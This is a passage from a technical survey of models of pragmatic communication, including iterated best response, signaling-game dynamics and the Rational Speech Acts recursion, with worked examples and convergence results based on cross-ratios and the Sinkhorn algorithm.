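Franke's 2011 rules would prevent this escape if the driver's first interpretations came from a lexicon. Franke shows that players in interpretation games use and interpret utterances truthfully at every depth, so a flag that literally means "stop" can never come to mean a turn. Their highest possible success rate with these flags is then 2/3.

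In other games, a chain can fail to reach a better code even when that code is truthful. Suppose "all" has a prior probability of 0.8 in the some-all game. Both chains end with the listener concluding "all" whatever he hears, so he is right 80% of the time. A speaker who means "all" has no reason to avoid "some", since he understands her either way. If she uses the two words equally often, "some" is still twice as likely to come from her as from a speaker who means "some but not all", so the listener still concludes "all". With the ordinary code he would be right every time, but again both players would have to change.

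Franke replies that if the speaker thinks there is even a tiny chance that the listener's prior is more balanced, she should say "all" when she means it, because such a listener might misunderstand "some". Then only speakers who mean "some but not all" say "some", and the implicature returns. Franke also doubts that priors this uneven occur in the contexts the model is meant to describe. The first reply is more convincing, since speakers are rarely certain what their listeners expect.

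### Two perfect codes

Even when the process reaches a perfect code, its starting point can determine which one. In Sally and Robin's curry example, suppose Robin initially follows the ordinary meaning of each word with probability 0.6. When Sally wants mild, saying "mild" works with probability 0.6 and saying "hot" works with probability 0.4, so she says "mild". By the same reasoning, she says "hot" when she wants hot. Robin's best response is then to follow the ordinary meanings every time, which gives them the ordinary code.

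If 0.6 is changed to 0.4, Sally does better by saying "hot" when she wants mild and "mild" when she wants hot. Robin responds by completely reversing the words' meanings, and their success is again 1. At exactly 0.5, the words work equally well, and if the players split ties evenly, they keep babbling.

More generally, let $a$ be the probability that Robin cooks mild on hearing "mild", and $b$ the probability that he cooks mild on hearing "hot". Sally uses the ordinary code if $a$ is greater than $b$ and the reverse if $b$ is greater than $a$, however small the difference. If Robin cooks mild 90% of the time on hearing "mild" and 91% of the time on hearing "hot", Sally's best response is to reverse the words. This raises her chance of success by only one percentage point, but Robin's next response makes the reversed code perfect.

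A literal listener who knows English starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, about as far from the boundary as possible. But requiring players to tell the truth doesn't always leave only one perfect code. In the permission game, Franke points out a second one:

| What the parent permits | ordinary code | alternative code |
|---|---|---|
| only cake | "you may have cake" | "you may have cake or ice cream" |
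| only ice cream | "you may have ice cream" | "you may have ice cream" |
| either | "you may have cake or ice cream" | "you may have cake" |

Every sentence in the alternative code is literally true when the parent uses it, and a child who knows the code understands perfectly. Several standard methods for eliminating implausible equilibria fail to rule this code out. Some exclude an equilibrium only if another would benefit one player without harming the other, but both players already have the highest possible payoff. Others test how the listener would respond to unexpected messages, but this code has none. A chain of best responses that started from the alternative code would stay there, but IBR selects the ordinary code because it starts from literal meaning.

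### When both players revise at once

The rising-payoff argument requires the players to take turns. If they revise at the same time, each responds to a policy that the other is about to abandon. Suppose Sally starts with the ordinary code and Robin with the reverse:

| Round | Sally's code | Robin's code | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ordinary | reversed | 0 |
| 1 | reversed | ordinary | 0 |
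| 2 | ordinary | reversed | 0 |

When two agents start with different codes and both revise at the same time, each adopts the code the other has just used, so they swap codes in every round and never understand each other. If just one of them had revised, their codes would have matched immediately.

The table contains two separate chains. In the first, Sally in round 0, Robin in round 1 and Sally in round 2 all use the ordinary code. In the second, Robin in round 0, Sally in round 1 and Robin in round 2 all use the reversed code. Each chain is already at a fixed point and has a success rate of 1. The failure comes from pairing a speaker from one chain with a listener from the other.

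Franke's two chains have the same structure and usually agree because they start from the same lexicon. But they can disagree, for example when "all" has a prior probability of 0.6 and players have no preference for true utterances. In that case, the listener from one chain always concludes "all", so he would be right only 60% of the time if he met the speaker from the other chain, even though she would be using a perfect code.

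The swapping ends if Sally and Robin don't always revise at the same time. If each independently revises with probability one half in every round, there is an even chance each round that exactly one of them revises. They then match and have no reason to change again. This takes two rounds on average.

### Opposed interests

With opposed interests, a chain can cycle even when the players take turns. In Jäger and Ebert's dinner with the hostile Rasmus, Sally receives 1 if she gets the curry she likes and −1 if she doesn't, and his payoffs are the reverse. The chain starts with a Rasmus who believes whatever she says:

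| Depth | Policy | Sally's payoff after this move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rasmus cooks hot on hearing "mild" and mild on hearing "hot" | |
| 1 | Sally says "hot" when she wants mild and "mild" when she wants hot | 1 |
| 2 | Rasmus cooks mild on hearing "mild" and hot on hearing "hot" | −1 |
| 3 | Sally says "mild" when she wants mild and "hot" when she wants hot | 1 |
| 4 | Rasmus does the same as at depth 0 | −1 |

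From here the sequence repeats every four moves, so Sally's limit prediction contains both the honest policy and its reverse. The players' payoffs always add up to zero, so there is no shared payoff for their moves to increase. The game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, but a chain that starts with a credulous Rasmus never reaches it, because at every step one response is strictly better than the other.

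### Partly opposed interests and cheap talk

Best responses can settle even when the speaker's and listener's interests differ somewhat. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, study a standard economic model in which the speaker can send any message without penalty. The speaker knows a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the speaker wants the action to be somewhat higher. For example, a job applicant might know her own ability and want the employer to overestimate it a little.

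In this model, the players can share only approximate information. Speakers whose numbers fall in the same interval send the same message, and there are equilibria with every number of intervals from one up to some maximum. With one interval, the message is uninformative.

Gordon and colleagues also assume that messages have a fixed order, from low to high, and that players respect it. Speakers with higher numbers never send lower messages, and listeners never respond to a higher message with a lower action. This assumption rules out reversed codes and determines how listeners interpret unused messages. If every speaker sends the middle of three messages, the listener must attribute the lowest message to a speaker at 0 and the highest to a speaker at 1.

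This interpretation makes babbling unstable. Suppose all numbers are equally likely, losses grow with the square of the error, and the speaker wants an action 0.05 above her number. If every speaker sends the middle message, the listener responds to the three messages with actions of 0, 0.5 and 1. Speakers below 0.2 then prefer the lowest message and speakers above 0.7 prefer the highest, so the messages become informative. Further best responses eventually divide the numbers into three intervals, with boundaries at 4/30 and 14/30 and actions of 2/30, 9/30 and 22/30.

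Gordon and colleagues prove that, if there are enough messages and a regularity condition holds, as it does in this example, the process reaches the equilibrium with the most intervals from every ordered starting point. They follow two sequences of best responses, one starting from the lowest possible policies and the other from the highest. The low sequence rises, the high sequence falls, and every other sequence stays between them, so when the two meet, every other sequence reaches the same equilibrium.

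This holds even though both players revise at once in the model. Sally and Robin could not keep swapping codes there, because one of them would have to use a reversed code, which the model does not allow. But the starting point loses its influence only because the shared order already provides much of the information that a lexicon would. When the regularity condition fails, the two sequences may stop at different equilibria, so the outcome can again depend on the starting point.

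### Populations that stop at poor codes

In evolutionary models, populations whose members do not reason about each other can also settle on a poor code. In the replicator dynamics, one such model, the share of the population using a code grows if the code does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, shows that this process can get stuck at a code with several signals for one event or one signal for several events. The driver's flags have both faults, with two flags for "stop" and one for both turns.

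Pawlowitsch (2006), an earlier working paper, identifies which flawed codes are neutrally stable, meaning that a small group using a different code cannot do better than the rest. A neutrally stable code cannot have both an unused signal and an event that listeners never infer. The driver's code with evenly split ties meets this condition, because red, orange and green are all used and he sometimes makes each turn. The version that the players could escape does not meet it, because orange was unused and he never turned right.

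According to Skyrms, pooling becomes more likely as the difference in probability between the states grows, but it also reduces the players' payoffs less. A listener who always guesses the more likely of two states is right 90% of the time if that state has a probability of 0.9.

Individual learning can stop at the same codes. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyse two players who choose signals and interpretations in proportion to their past successes. Every option starts with the same weight, so no code has an initial advantage. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès prove that expected success rises on average and converges. But with three states and three signals, the players have a positive probability of ending up with a code like the driver's, which succeeds 2/3 of the time. Early chance successes play the role that the initial listener plays in IBR.

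Occasional random changes can free a population from such a code. In *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013) model a finite population whose members usually copy the most successful individual but sometimes change part of their code at random. Suppose everyone signals "stop" with red and both "left" and "right" with green, and would interpret green as "left" and orange as "stop". Someone who starts interpreting orange as "right" loses nothing, because nobody uses orange, so others may copy the change. Once they have, anyone who signals "right" with orange does better than the rest, so the others tend to copy that too.

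Fox and colleagues prove that when random changes are rare enough, the population spends almost all its time using a single code of the highest possible efficiency. The code it uses changes over time because the random changes never stop.

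## Rational Speech Acts and the quantity its recursion increases

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, replaces IBR's best responses with soft ones and its forced interpretations with degrees of belief. These changes alter what the recursion improves from one step to the next.

### The speaker and the listener

The recursion usually begins with the literal listener. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a speaker who asks how sure each utterance would make this listener of her meaning, and a second listener who uses Bayes' rule to work out what such a speaker must have meant. Further players can respond in the same way. With $\ell(m,u)$ for the lexicon's entry and $S_t$ and $L_t$ for the policies at depth $t$, the rules are:

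$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto \ell(m,u)\, p(m)$$
$$S_t(u \mid m) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log L_{t-1}(m \mid u) - c(u)]\bigr)$$
$$L_{t+1}(m \mid u) \propto p(m)\, S_t(u \mid m)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that each row is rescaled to sum to one. The term in square brackets is the utility of the utterance. The logarithm in it is 0 if the listener becomes certain of the right meaning, −0.69 if he gives that meaning a probability of 1/2, −2.3 at 1/10, and minus infinity at 0.

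The rationality parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours utterances with higher utility. When $\alpha$ is near 0, she picks almost at random among the true utterances. As it grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best one. When $\alpha$ is 1 and no utterance carries a penalty, she uses each one in proportion to the probability the listener would assign to the true state after hearing it.

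Most RSA papers give a speaker and the listener who responds to her the same number, so their "L1" is the depth-2 listener here.

### One round with three faces

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, use a lexicon adapted from an experiment by Adam Vogel and colleagues. The speaker has one of three faces in mind and can say one word:

| Face | "hat" | "glasses" | "moustache" |
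|---|---|---|---|
| moustache only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| glasses and moustache | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| hat and glasses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the faces are equally likely, the words are free and $\alpha$ is 1. The literal listener is certain when he hears "hat" and divides his belief evenly between two faces when he hears either of the other words. For the face with the hat, "hat" therefore has a weight of 1 and "glasses" a weight of 1/2, which become 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. The depth-1 speaker's full policy is:

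| Face | says "hat" | says "glasses" | says "moustache" |
|---|---|---|---|
| moustache only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| glasses and moustache | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| hat and glasses | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The depth-2 listener reads down the columns. The speaker says "glasses" half the time for the middle face and a third of the time for the face with the hat, so he gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5:

| Listener hears | moustache only | glasses and moustache | hat and glasses |
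|---|---|---|---|
| "hat" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "glasses" | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| "moustache" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The listener thinks the middle face is more likely because a speaker who meant the other face could have said "hat". If $\alpha$ were 2, that speaker would say "hat" four times in five, and the listener's belief in the middle face would rise from 3/5 to 5/7. Keeping $\alpha$ at 1 and adding another round would instead raise it from 3/5 to 9/13, or about 0.69.

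### How RSA differs from IBR

An RSA speaker cares about what the listener believes, while an IBR speaker cares about what the listener does. The logarithm in the RSA speaker's utility makes her especially averse to leaving the listener with almost no belief in the truth. Raising that belief from 0.01 to 0.1 is worth as much to her as raising it from 0.1 to 1. An IBR speaker would value the second change ten times as highly as the first.

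This difference is separate from whether her choices are graded. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* simulates a speaker who values accurate belief but always chooses a best utterance. She has drawn a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and can say "blue", "green", "circle" or "square". She always says "circle" for the blue circle, so a listener who hears "blue" becomes certain that she has the blue square. If she used soft responses with $\alpha$ at 1, she would say "blue" a third of the time when she had the blue circle, and the listener would assign the blue square a probability of only 3/5.

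Soft responses also remove the problem of unexpected messages. As long as $\alpha$ is finite, the speaker gives every true utterance some probability, so the listener can apply Bayes' rule to any utterance that is true in at least one state. This helps in the some-all game when the phrase "some but not all" is available at a cost of 0.1. IBR with unbiased beliefs found no implicature there because no speaker said "some". In RSA with $\alpha$ at 1, the depth-1 speaker says "some" 36% of the time when she means "some but not all" and 33% of the time when she means "all", so the depth-2 listener favours the implicature only slightly, with a probability of 0.52. With $\alpha$ at 10, she hardly ever says "some", but the probability rises to 0.73 because a speaker who does say it is more likely to be avoiding the long phrase.

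In the permission game, the same feature prevents the basic RSA model from deriving the free choice inference. IBR derived it because the depth-2 listener didn't expect the sentence with "or" and returned to his prior. Schwarz points out that the inference disappears if the listener instead expects a soft speaker, even one with a very high $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, a depth-2 listener who hears "you may have cake or ice cream" gives "either" a probability of 0.24, which is below his prior of 1/3. The basic RSA model therefore handles unexpected messages more simply than IBR but isn't the better model of every inference.

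RSA is also stricter about truth than Franke's 2009 model, in which the speaker may say something false if it works better. In RSA, if an utterance is false of a meaning, the literal listener gives that meaning a probability of 0 and the speaker's utility is minus infinity. The speaker never uses the utterance for that meaning, and the next listener never infers that meaning from it. The same holds at every depth. This restriction depends on exact zeros, so it does not apply in a graded lexicon where every entry is positive.

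### The conjecture that more depth always helps

When speaker and listener share interests, expected success minus cost never falls along a chain of best responses. Many researchers expected something similar of RSA, and Yuan, Monroe and colleagues (2018) tested the idea by simulation in *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model*.

They set $\alpha$ to 1 and all utterance costs to zero, and made all meanings equally likely. Each step of the recursion then just rescales the rows or columns of the lexicon. In one of their examples, "blue" is true of two colours and "cyan" is true of only one of them, so the example has the same structure as the some-all game.

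In the some-all game, a depth-$n$ RSA listener with $\alpha = 1$ who hears "some" gives "some but not all" a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, whichever literal agent the chain started from. This probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, so most of the improvement comes early. It is still only 0.98 after fifty steps, whereas IBR reaches certainty at depth 2.

For larger games, Yuan and colleagues generated 200 random lexicons of each size, with 10 to 50 meanings and as many utterances. Each utterance was true of each meaning with probability 0.1. They then paired the speaker at each depth from 1 to 50 with a listener one step below her, and calculated how often he would guess correctly if he guessed in proportion to his beliefs. Accuracy rose with depth at every size, mostly in the first few steps. (In a ten-by-ten lexicon of this kind, three or four meanings on average have no true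 utterance at all, so many of these games had no perfect code to find.)

Accuracy rose further when both players kept only their few most likely options at each step. Keeping two options worked better than keeping one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players who keep just one quickly form one-to-one codes that may not match each other. They found similar results with a table of 261 one-word descriptions and 128 colour categories, which they built from people's conversations in a colour-matching game.

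These results are good evidence about random lexicons at $\alpha = 1$, but Yuan and colleagues did not vary $\alpha$ or prove a general theorem about accuracy.

### Entropy plus utility

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy found the quantity that RSA does increase. Let $W$ be expected utility, averaged over meanings and utterances:

$$W(S,L) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_u S(u \mid m)\,[\log L(m \mid u) - c(u)]$$

Let $H_S(U \mid M)$ be the speaker's conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable her utterance is to someone who already knows her meaning:

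$$H_S(U \mid M) = -\sum_m p(m) \sum_u S(u \mid m) \log S(u \mid m)$$

It is 0 if she always uses the same utterance for the same meaning, and 0.69 if she always tosses a coin between two. Each RSA update maximizes the following sum while holding the other player's policy fixed:

$$G_\alpha(S,L) = H_S(U \mid M) + \alpha\, W(S,L)$$

The proof treats the two updates separately. Hold the listener fixed and consider one meaning. The speaker wants the probabilities $S(u \mid m)$ that maximize entropy plus $\alpha$ times utility. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one utterance to another must gain nothing, so this expression must have the same value for every utterance she uses:

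$$-\log S(u \mid m) - 1 + \alpha\,[\log L(m \mid u) - c(u)]$$

Solving for $S(u \mid m)$ gives the RSA speaker's rule. When the listener is fixed, the sum is concave in the speaker's policy and has a single peak, so this solution is the maximum.

When the speaker is held fixed, her entropy and average cost don't depend on the listener, so he can affect the sum only through the expected logarithm of the probability he gives to the true meaning. This expectation is largest when his beliefs are the correct conditional probabilities, which Bayes' rule gives.

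Since neither update can lower the sum, it never falls along the chain:

$$G_\alpha(S_1,L_0) \le G_\alpha(S_1,L_2) \le G_\alpha(S_3,L_2) \le G_\alpha(S_3,L_4) \le \dots$$

Mathematicians call this procedure alternating maximization. In the game with three faces and $\alpha = 1$, the first four values of the sum are −0.096, −0.062, −0.046 and −0.035. Expected utility happens to rise as well, from −0.539 to −0.452.

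Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret the sum as a principle of least effort, in which random speech takes no effort and more selective speech takes more. The utility separately includes penalties for things such as the length of a phrase. The theorem doesn't depend on this interpretation.

The sum can also be increased without anyone reasoning in steps. *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky, 2021) trained small neural networks to increase it by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network's parameters. The task was to pick one of three colours from a person's description. A literal listener chose correctly 83.4% of the time, a listener after one RSA round 87.3%, and the gradient-trained listener 87.4%. But a higher sum does not necessarily mean more natural speech. The speakers in both pragmatic models matched people's word choices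 less often than the literal speaker did. For one grey target, the RSA speaker preferred "blue", which separated the target more clearly from the other two colours.

### When reasoning makes communication worse

The listener's update leaves entropy unchanged, so any increase in the sum must come from expected utility, which his update therefore can't lower. The speaker's update can lower expected utility, but only if her entropy rises enough to compensate.

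Sally and Robin's curry game shows this with simple numbers. Suppose the lexicon is graded, so that Robin initially gives each word its usual meaning with probability 0.9. The two tastes are equally likely, the words are free and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Sally's rule then takes the square root of Robin's odds. His odds of 9 to 1 become her odds of 3 to 1, so she uses the usual word three times in four:

| Speaker and listener | Sally uses the usual word | Robin's belief in the usual meaning | Expected utility | Entropy | Sum |
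|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| depth 1 and depth 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.655 | 0.562 | 0.235 |
| depth 1 and depth 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.562 | 0.562 | 0.281 |
| depth 3 and depth 2 | 0.63 | 0.75 | −0.690 | 0.657 | 0.312 |
| depth 3 and depth 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.657 | 0.657 | 0.328 |

The sum rises at every step. Expected utility rises when Robin updates, but it falls from −0.562 to −0.690 when Sally updates, and Robin's next update recovers only part of the loss. Sally and Robin become less informative because, at this value of $\alpha$, the gain in randomness outweighs the loss in understanding. The sum would be 0.347 if they babbled and 0 if they used a perfect code.

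Accuracy falls too, and even Robin's own update can reduce it. If he guesses in proportion to his beliefs, he is right 70% of the time in the first row and 62.5% in the second. His new beliefs are better calibrated to what Sally does, which improves the expected logarithm, but his earlier overconfidence in the likelier meaning made him right more often. Neither player's update is therefore guaranteed to increase accuracy, the measure that Yuan and colleagues used.

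Zaslavsky and colleagues demonstrate the fall in expected utility with a graded version of the three-face lexicon. They run two simulations from the same literal listener, with $\alpha$ at 0.9 and at 1.2. The sum rises in both, but expected utility rises at 1.2 and falls at 0.9, so the conjecture is false for expected utility. A shorter paper by Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*, gives another example with $\alpha$ at about 0.955. There the initial listener assigns nearly all the probability to one meaning of each utterance, so the players begin with an almost perfect code, and further reasoning degrades it.

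Earlier simulations probably missed such cases because of where they started. With a lexicon of zeros and ones, a literal speaker who chooses evenly among the true utterances has the highest entropy a truthful speaker can have. Later speakers can't exceed that entropy and the sum can't fall, so expected utility never drops below its value for the literal speaker and the listener who responds to her. A chain that starts from the literal listener doesn't meet this condition exactly, but its first speaker is often close to it. A graded lexicon can start the chain with a much more selective speaker, so entropy can rise considerably afterward.

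The result also shows, contrary to a common view, that greater depth can't make up for a low $\alpha$, which leaves the speaker not selective enough. In the curry game, extra depth at $\alpha = 0.5$ makes communication worse, because it takes the players further in maximizing a quantity that $\alpha$ determines.

### What a rising sum guarantees

The sum has an upper limit, because entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of utterances and expected utility can't exceed 0. Since the sum also never falls, it must converge. Zaslavsky and colleagues also prove that every fixed point of the recursion is a stationary point of the sum, where small changes to either policy have no first-order effect on it.

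Neither result shows that the policies themselves converge. They could in principle keep changing while the sum approaches its limit. The same gap is known to arise with the EM algorithm, a statistical method that alternates between estimating missing data and re-estimating a model's parameters. Each EM step improves the fit to the data or leaves it unchanged, but Noll (2026), in *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques*, notes that the parameters may cycle or approach a continuum of points. Even under a regularity condition that practical problems meet, Noll can prove convergence for only part of the parameter vector without further assumptions. Zaslavsky and colleagues acknowledge the gap for RSA in a footnote, which cites older work for the conditions under which more than the value converges.

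A fixed point is also not always the best available. In the curry game with $\alpha = 2$, babbling is a fixed point with a sum of −0.69, while both perfect codes have a sum of 0.

This is possible because the sum is concave in each player's policy separately but not jointly. If it were jointly concave, the average of two pairs of policies would score at least as much as the average of their scores. The ordinary code and its reversal both score 0, but averaging them gives babbling, which scores $(1-\alpha)\log 2$. This is negative for any $\alpha$ above 1, so the sum has two peaks with lower values between them. An alternating procedure climbs from its starting point without comparing the peaks. With $\alpha$ at 2, a Robin who starts with a belief of 0.6 in the usual meanings moves to 0.69 and then 0.84, while one who starts at 0.4 moves just as quickly towards the reversed code.

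Separate peaks like these can't occur when $\alpha$ is 1 or less. For each meaning and utterance, the part of the sum that involves probabilities can be rewritten as:

$$-S\log S + \alpha\, S\log L = -(1-\alpha)\,S\log S - \alpha\, S\log\frac{S}{L}$$

Both terms on the right are jointly concave for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The starting point can still matter in this range, because zeros in the lexicon permanently exclude some policies and because at $\alpha = 1$ the maximum can be a flat ridge instead of a point. In the curry game at $\alpha = 1$, a Robin who starts at 0.9 stays there, as does one who starts at 0.7, and the sum is 0 in both cases.

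### Replacing entropy with information

Because RSA rewards the speaker's entropy, it favours random variation even when that variation does nothing for the listener. Zaslavsky and colleagues propose a variant without this bias, called RD-RSA after rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. Instead of maximizing entropy, the players minimize the information that utterances carry about meanings, and weigh this against utility:

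$$F_\alpha(S,L) = I_S(M;U) - \alpha\, W(S,L)$$

Here $I_S(M;U)$ is the mutual information between meanings and utterances. It equals $H_S(U) - H_S(U \mid M)$, where $H_S(U)$ is the entropy of the speaker's utterances overall. Therefore $F_\alpha = H_S(U) - G_\alpha$, and an RSA speaker in effect tries to minimize $F_\alpha$ while also using as varied a vocabulary as possible.

The listener still follows Bayes' rule. The speaker's new rule multiplies the old weight by $\bar S(u)$, the overall frequency with which the previous speaker used the utterance:

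$$S(u \mid m) \propto \bar S(u)\, \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log L(m \mid u) - c(u)]\bigr)$$

In the three-face game, a literal speaker says "glasses" a third of the time overall and "hat" a sixth of the time. A listener responding to her is certain that "hat" means the face with the hat, and gives that face a probability of 1/2 on hearing "glasses". With $\alpha = 1$, the next RSA speaker therefore gives "hat" twice the weight of "glasses" for that face. An RD-RSA speaker also multiplies each weight by the word's overall frequency, which gives 1/6 × 1 for "hat" and 1/3 × 1/2 for "glasses". These are equal, so she chooses each word half the time, as the literal speaker did. At $\alpha = 1$, multiplying by the frequencies always undoes the listener's use of Bayes' rule, so RD-RSA stops immediately.

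The frequency term resembles a cost. *(RSA)^2* (2025) shows that a fixed cost has the same effect as a fixed weight on each utterance, but in RD-RSA the weights change every round because each speaker's policy determines the frequencies that the next speaker uses. An utterance that becomes more common therefore gets a further advantage.

The contrast between the models is clearest when the speaker has an extra word that is true of every face, such as "friend". For two values of $\alpha$, the table compares simple speakers, each paired with a listener who knows her policy. RSA prefers a higher $G_\alpha$ and RD-RSA a lower $F_\alpha$:

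| $\alpha$ | Speaker's policy | $G_\alpha$ | $F_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always says "friend" | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | chooses evenly among all true words | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 3 | uses one word for each face and never says "friend" | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3 | the same, but alternates at random between "moustache" and "friend" for the first face | 0.23 | 1.10 |

At 0.5, informing the listener has little value in either model. Zaslavsky and colleagues find that the optimal RSA speaker chooses almost evenly among the available words, while the optimal RD-RSA speaker always says "friend". At 3, the optimal speaker in both models lets the listener identify every face. The RSA speaker also uses the spare word as a synonym for one of the faces, because this raises entropy without making the faces harder to identify. Under RD-RSA, using the synonym and leaving it out are equally good.

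RD-RSA's behaviour seems more sensible at the low value, since a speaker who doesn't much care about being understood has no obvious reason to vary her words. The comparison at the high value is less decisive, because people do use synonyms. RD-RSA also shares RSA's main theoretical limitation, which is that its objective isn't jointly convex, so the alternating updates may not find the best pair of policies. The two models fit people's answers in Vogel's game about equally well. But in *Teasing apart models of pragmatics using optimal reference game design*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022) constructed a game in which the models favour opposite interpretations, and most participants chose the one that RD-RSA favours.

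## How the initial lexicon decides the limit of the recursion

When $\alpha$ is above 1, the sum that RSA increases can have several peaks. In small games, a single number from the lexicon predicts which peak the recursion approaches. The same number also explains why the starting point matters much less when $\alpha$ is below 1.

### The cross-ratio

Suppose each of Sally's curry words applies to its usual taste to degree 0.9 and to the other taste to degree 0.1. The cross-ratio of this table is the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other, or 0.9 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81. For any two meanings $m, m'$ and two utterances $u, u'$, the cross-ratio of a speaker's policy is:

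$$R = \frac{S(u \mid m)\, S(u' \mid m')}{S(u' \mid m)\, S(u \mid m')}$$

The definition for a listener is the same, with $L(m \mid u)$ in place of $S(u \mid m)$. In the curry game, a value above 1 favours the ordinary code, and a value below 1 the reversed one.

Multiplying a whole row or column by a number doesn't change $R$, because the number appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. Almost everything RSA does to a table is multiplication of this kind. The listener multiplies all the entries for a meaning by its prior, then divides all the entries for an utterance by their total. The speaker multiplies the entries for an utterance by $e^{-\alpha c(u)}$ and divides the entries for a meaning by their total. The prior, the costs and the totals therefore cancel. The speaker also raises each probability to the power $\alpha$, which raises $R$ to the power $\alpha$ as well.

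A full round consists of a speaker's update and the next listener's update. If the lexicon has no zeros, then after $t$ full rounds:

$$\log R_t = \alpha^t \log R_0$$

The invariance under rescaling was known before RSA. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) credits it to 1970 work by Fienberg and colleagues on tables of counts.

With equally likely tastes and free words, Sally's and Robin's tables stay symmetric, and Robin's odds on the usual meaning are the square root of $R$. If he starts with a belief of 0.6 in the usual meanings, his belief changes as follows:

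| $\alpha$ | start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If Robin starts at 0.4, the values are the mirror image of those in each row. The rows for $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1.2$ have completely different limits, but after two rounds they are only 0.06 apart. The behavior of someone who reasons for just a round or two would therefore reveal little about whether their $\alpha$ is above or below 1.

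### Below 1, the players forget the lexicon

If $\alpha$ is less than 1, $\alpha^t$ shrinks to zero and every cross-ratio approaches 1. The speaker's rows for any two meanings then become nearly proportional and, since each row sums to one, nearly equal. In the limit, her choice of words doesn't depend on what she means, so the listener learns nothing from it and returns to his prior. This holds for any number of meanings and utterances and for any prior and costs, provided the lexicon has no zeros.

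Costs still affect how often the speaker uses each utterance. In the limit, she uses $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha c(u)}$. If "hot" costs 1, "mild" costs 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, Sally ends up saying "hot" 38% of the time, whichever curry she wants.

### At exactly 1, the cross-ratio survives

When $\alpha$ is 1, the recursion preserves every cross-ratio. Yuan and colleagues use this to find the limit for two equally likely meanings and two free utterances. Write the lexicon as

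$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

In the limit, the rows and the columns both sum to one, so the table must have some number $p$ on one diagonal and $1-p$ on the other. Its cross-ratio is $p^2/(1-p)^2$, which must still equal $ad/bc$. Solving for $p$ gives:

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{ad}}{\sqrt{ad}+\sqrt{bc}}$$

Suppose "mild" applies to mild curry to degree 0.8 and to hot curry to degree 0.1, while "hot" applies to mild curry to degree 0.4 and to hot curry to degree 0.8. The cross-ratio is 0.64/0.04 = 16, so $p$ is 4/5. The literal listener assigns probability 0.89 to mild curry on hearing "mild" and 0.67 to hot curry on hearing "hot". These probabilities become 0.84 and 0.76 after one round, and 0.81 and 0.79 after two. The recursion evens out the reliability of the two words but preserves the overall strength of their association with the two tastes.

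When all meanings are equally likely and no utterance is penalised, alternately rescaling rows and columns at $\alpha = 1$ is the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, named after the mathematicians who analysed it in 1967. For a square table, the speaker's and listener's policies converge to the same limit if and only if the table has a positive diagonal, a set of nonzero entries with exactly one in each row and column. In a lexicon, a positive diagonal is a one-to-one code in which each utterance is true of its meaning. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017) applies the result to a teacher who chooses examples and a learner who interprets them.

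*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) proves that the alternation also converges for every other table, including rectangular ones, as long as no row or column is entirely zero. The speaker and the listener may then approach different tables. Suppose the red and orange flags on the building site are true only of "stop", while green is true of "stop", "left" and "right". No truthful code is one-to-one, because green is the only flag true of "left" or "right". The literal speaker uses green for "stop" with probability 1/3, and the next two speakers in the recursion do so with probabilities 1/15 and 1/63. In the limit, the speaker uses red or orange for "stop" and green for either turn, which is the code that succeeds two thirds of the time.

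### The nearest table with the right totals

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, extend this analysis to unequal priors and to utterances with different costs. Consider the joint table $P(m,u) = p(m)S(u \mid m)$, which gives the probability of each combination of meaning and utterance. In the limit at $\alpha = 1$, its total for each meaning is the prior $p(m)$, and its total for each utterance is proportional to $e^{-c(u)}$. Among all the tables with these totals, the limit is the one nearest to the starting table $M$ in relative entropy:

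$$D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_{m,u} P(m,u) \log \frac{P(m,u)}{M(m,u)}$$

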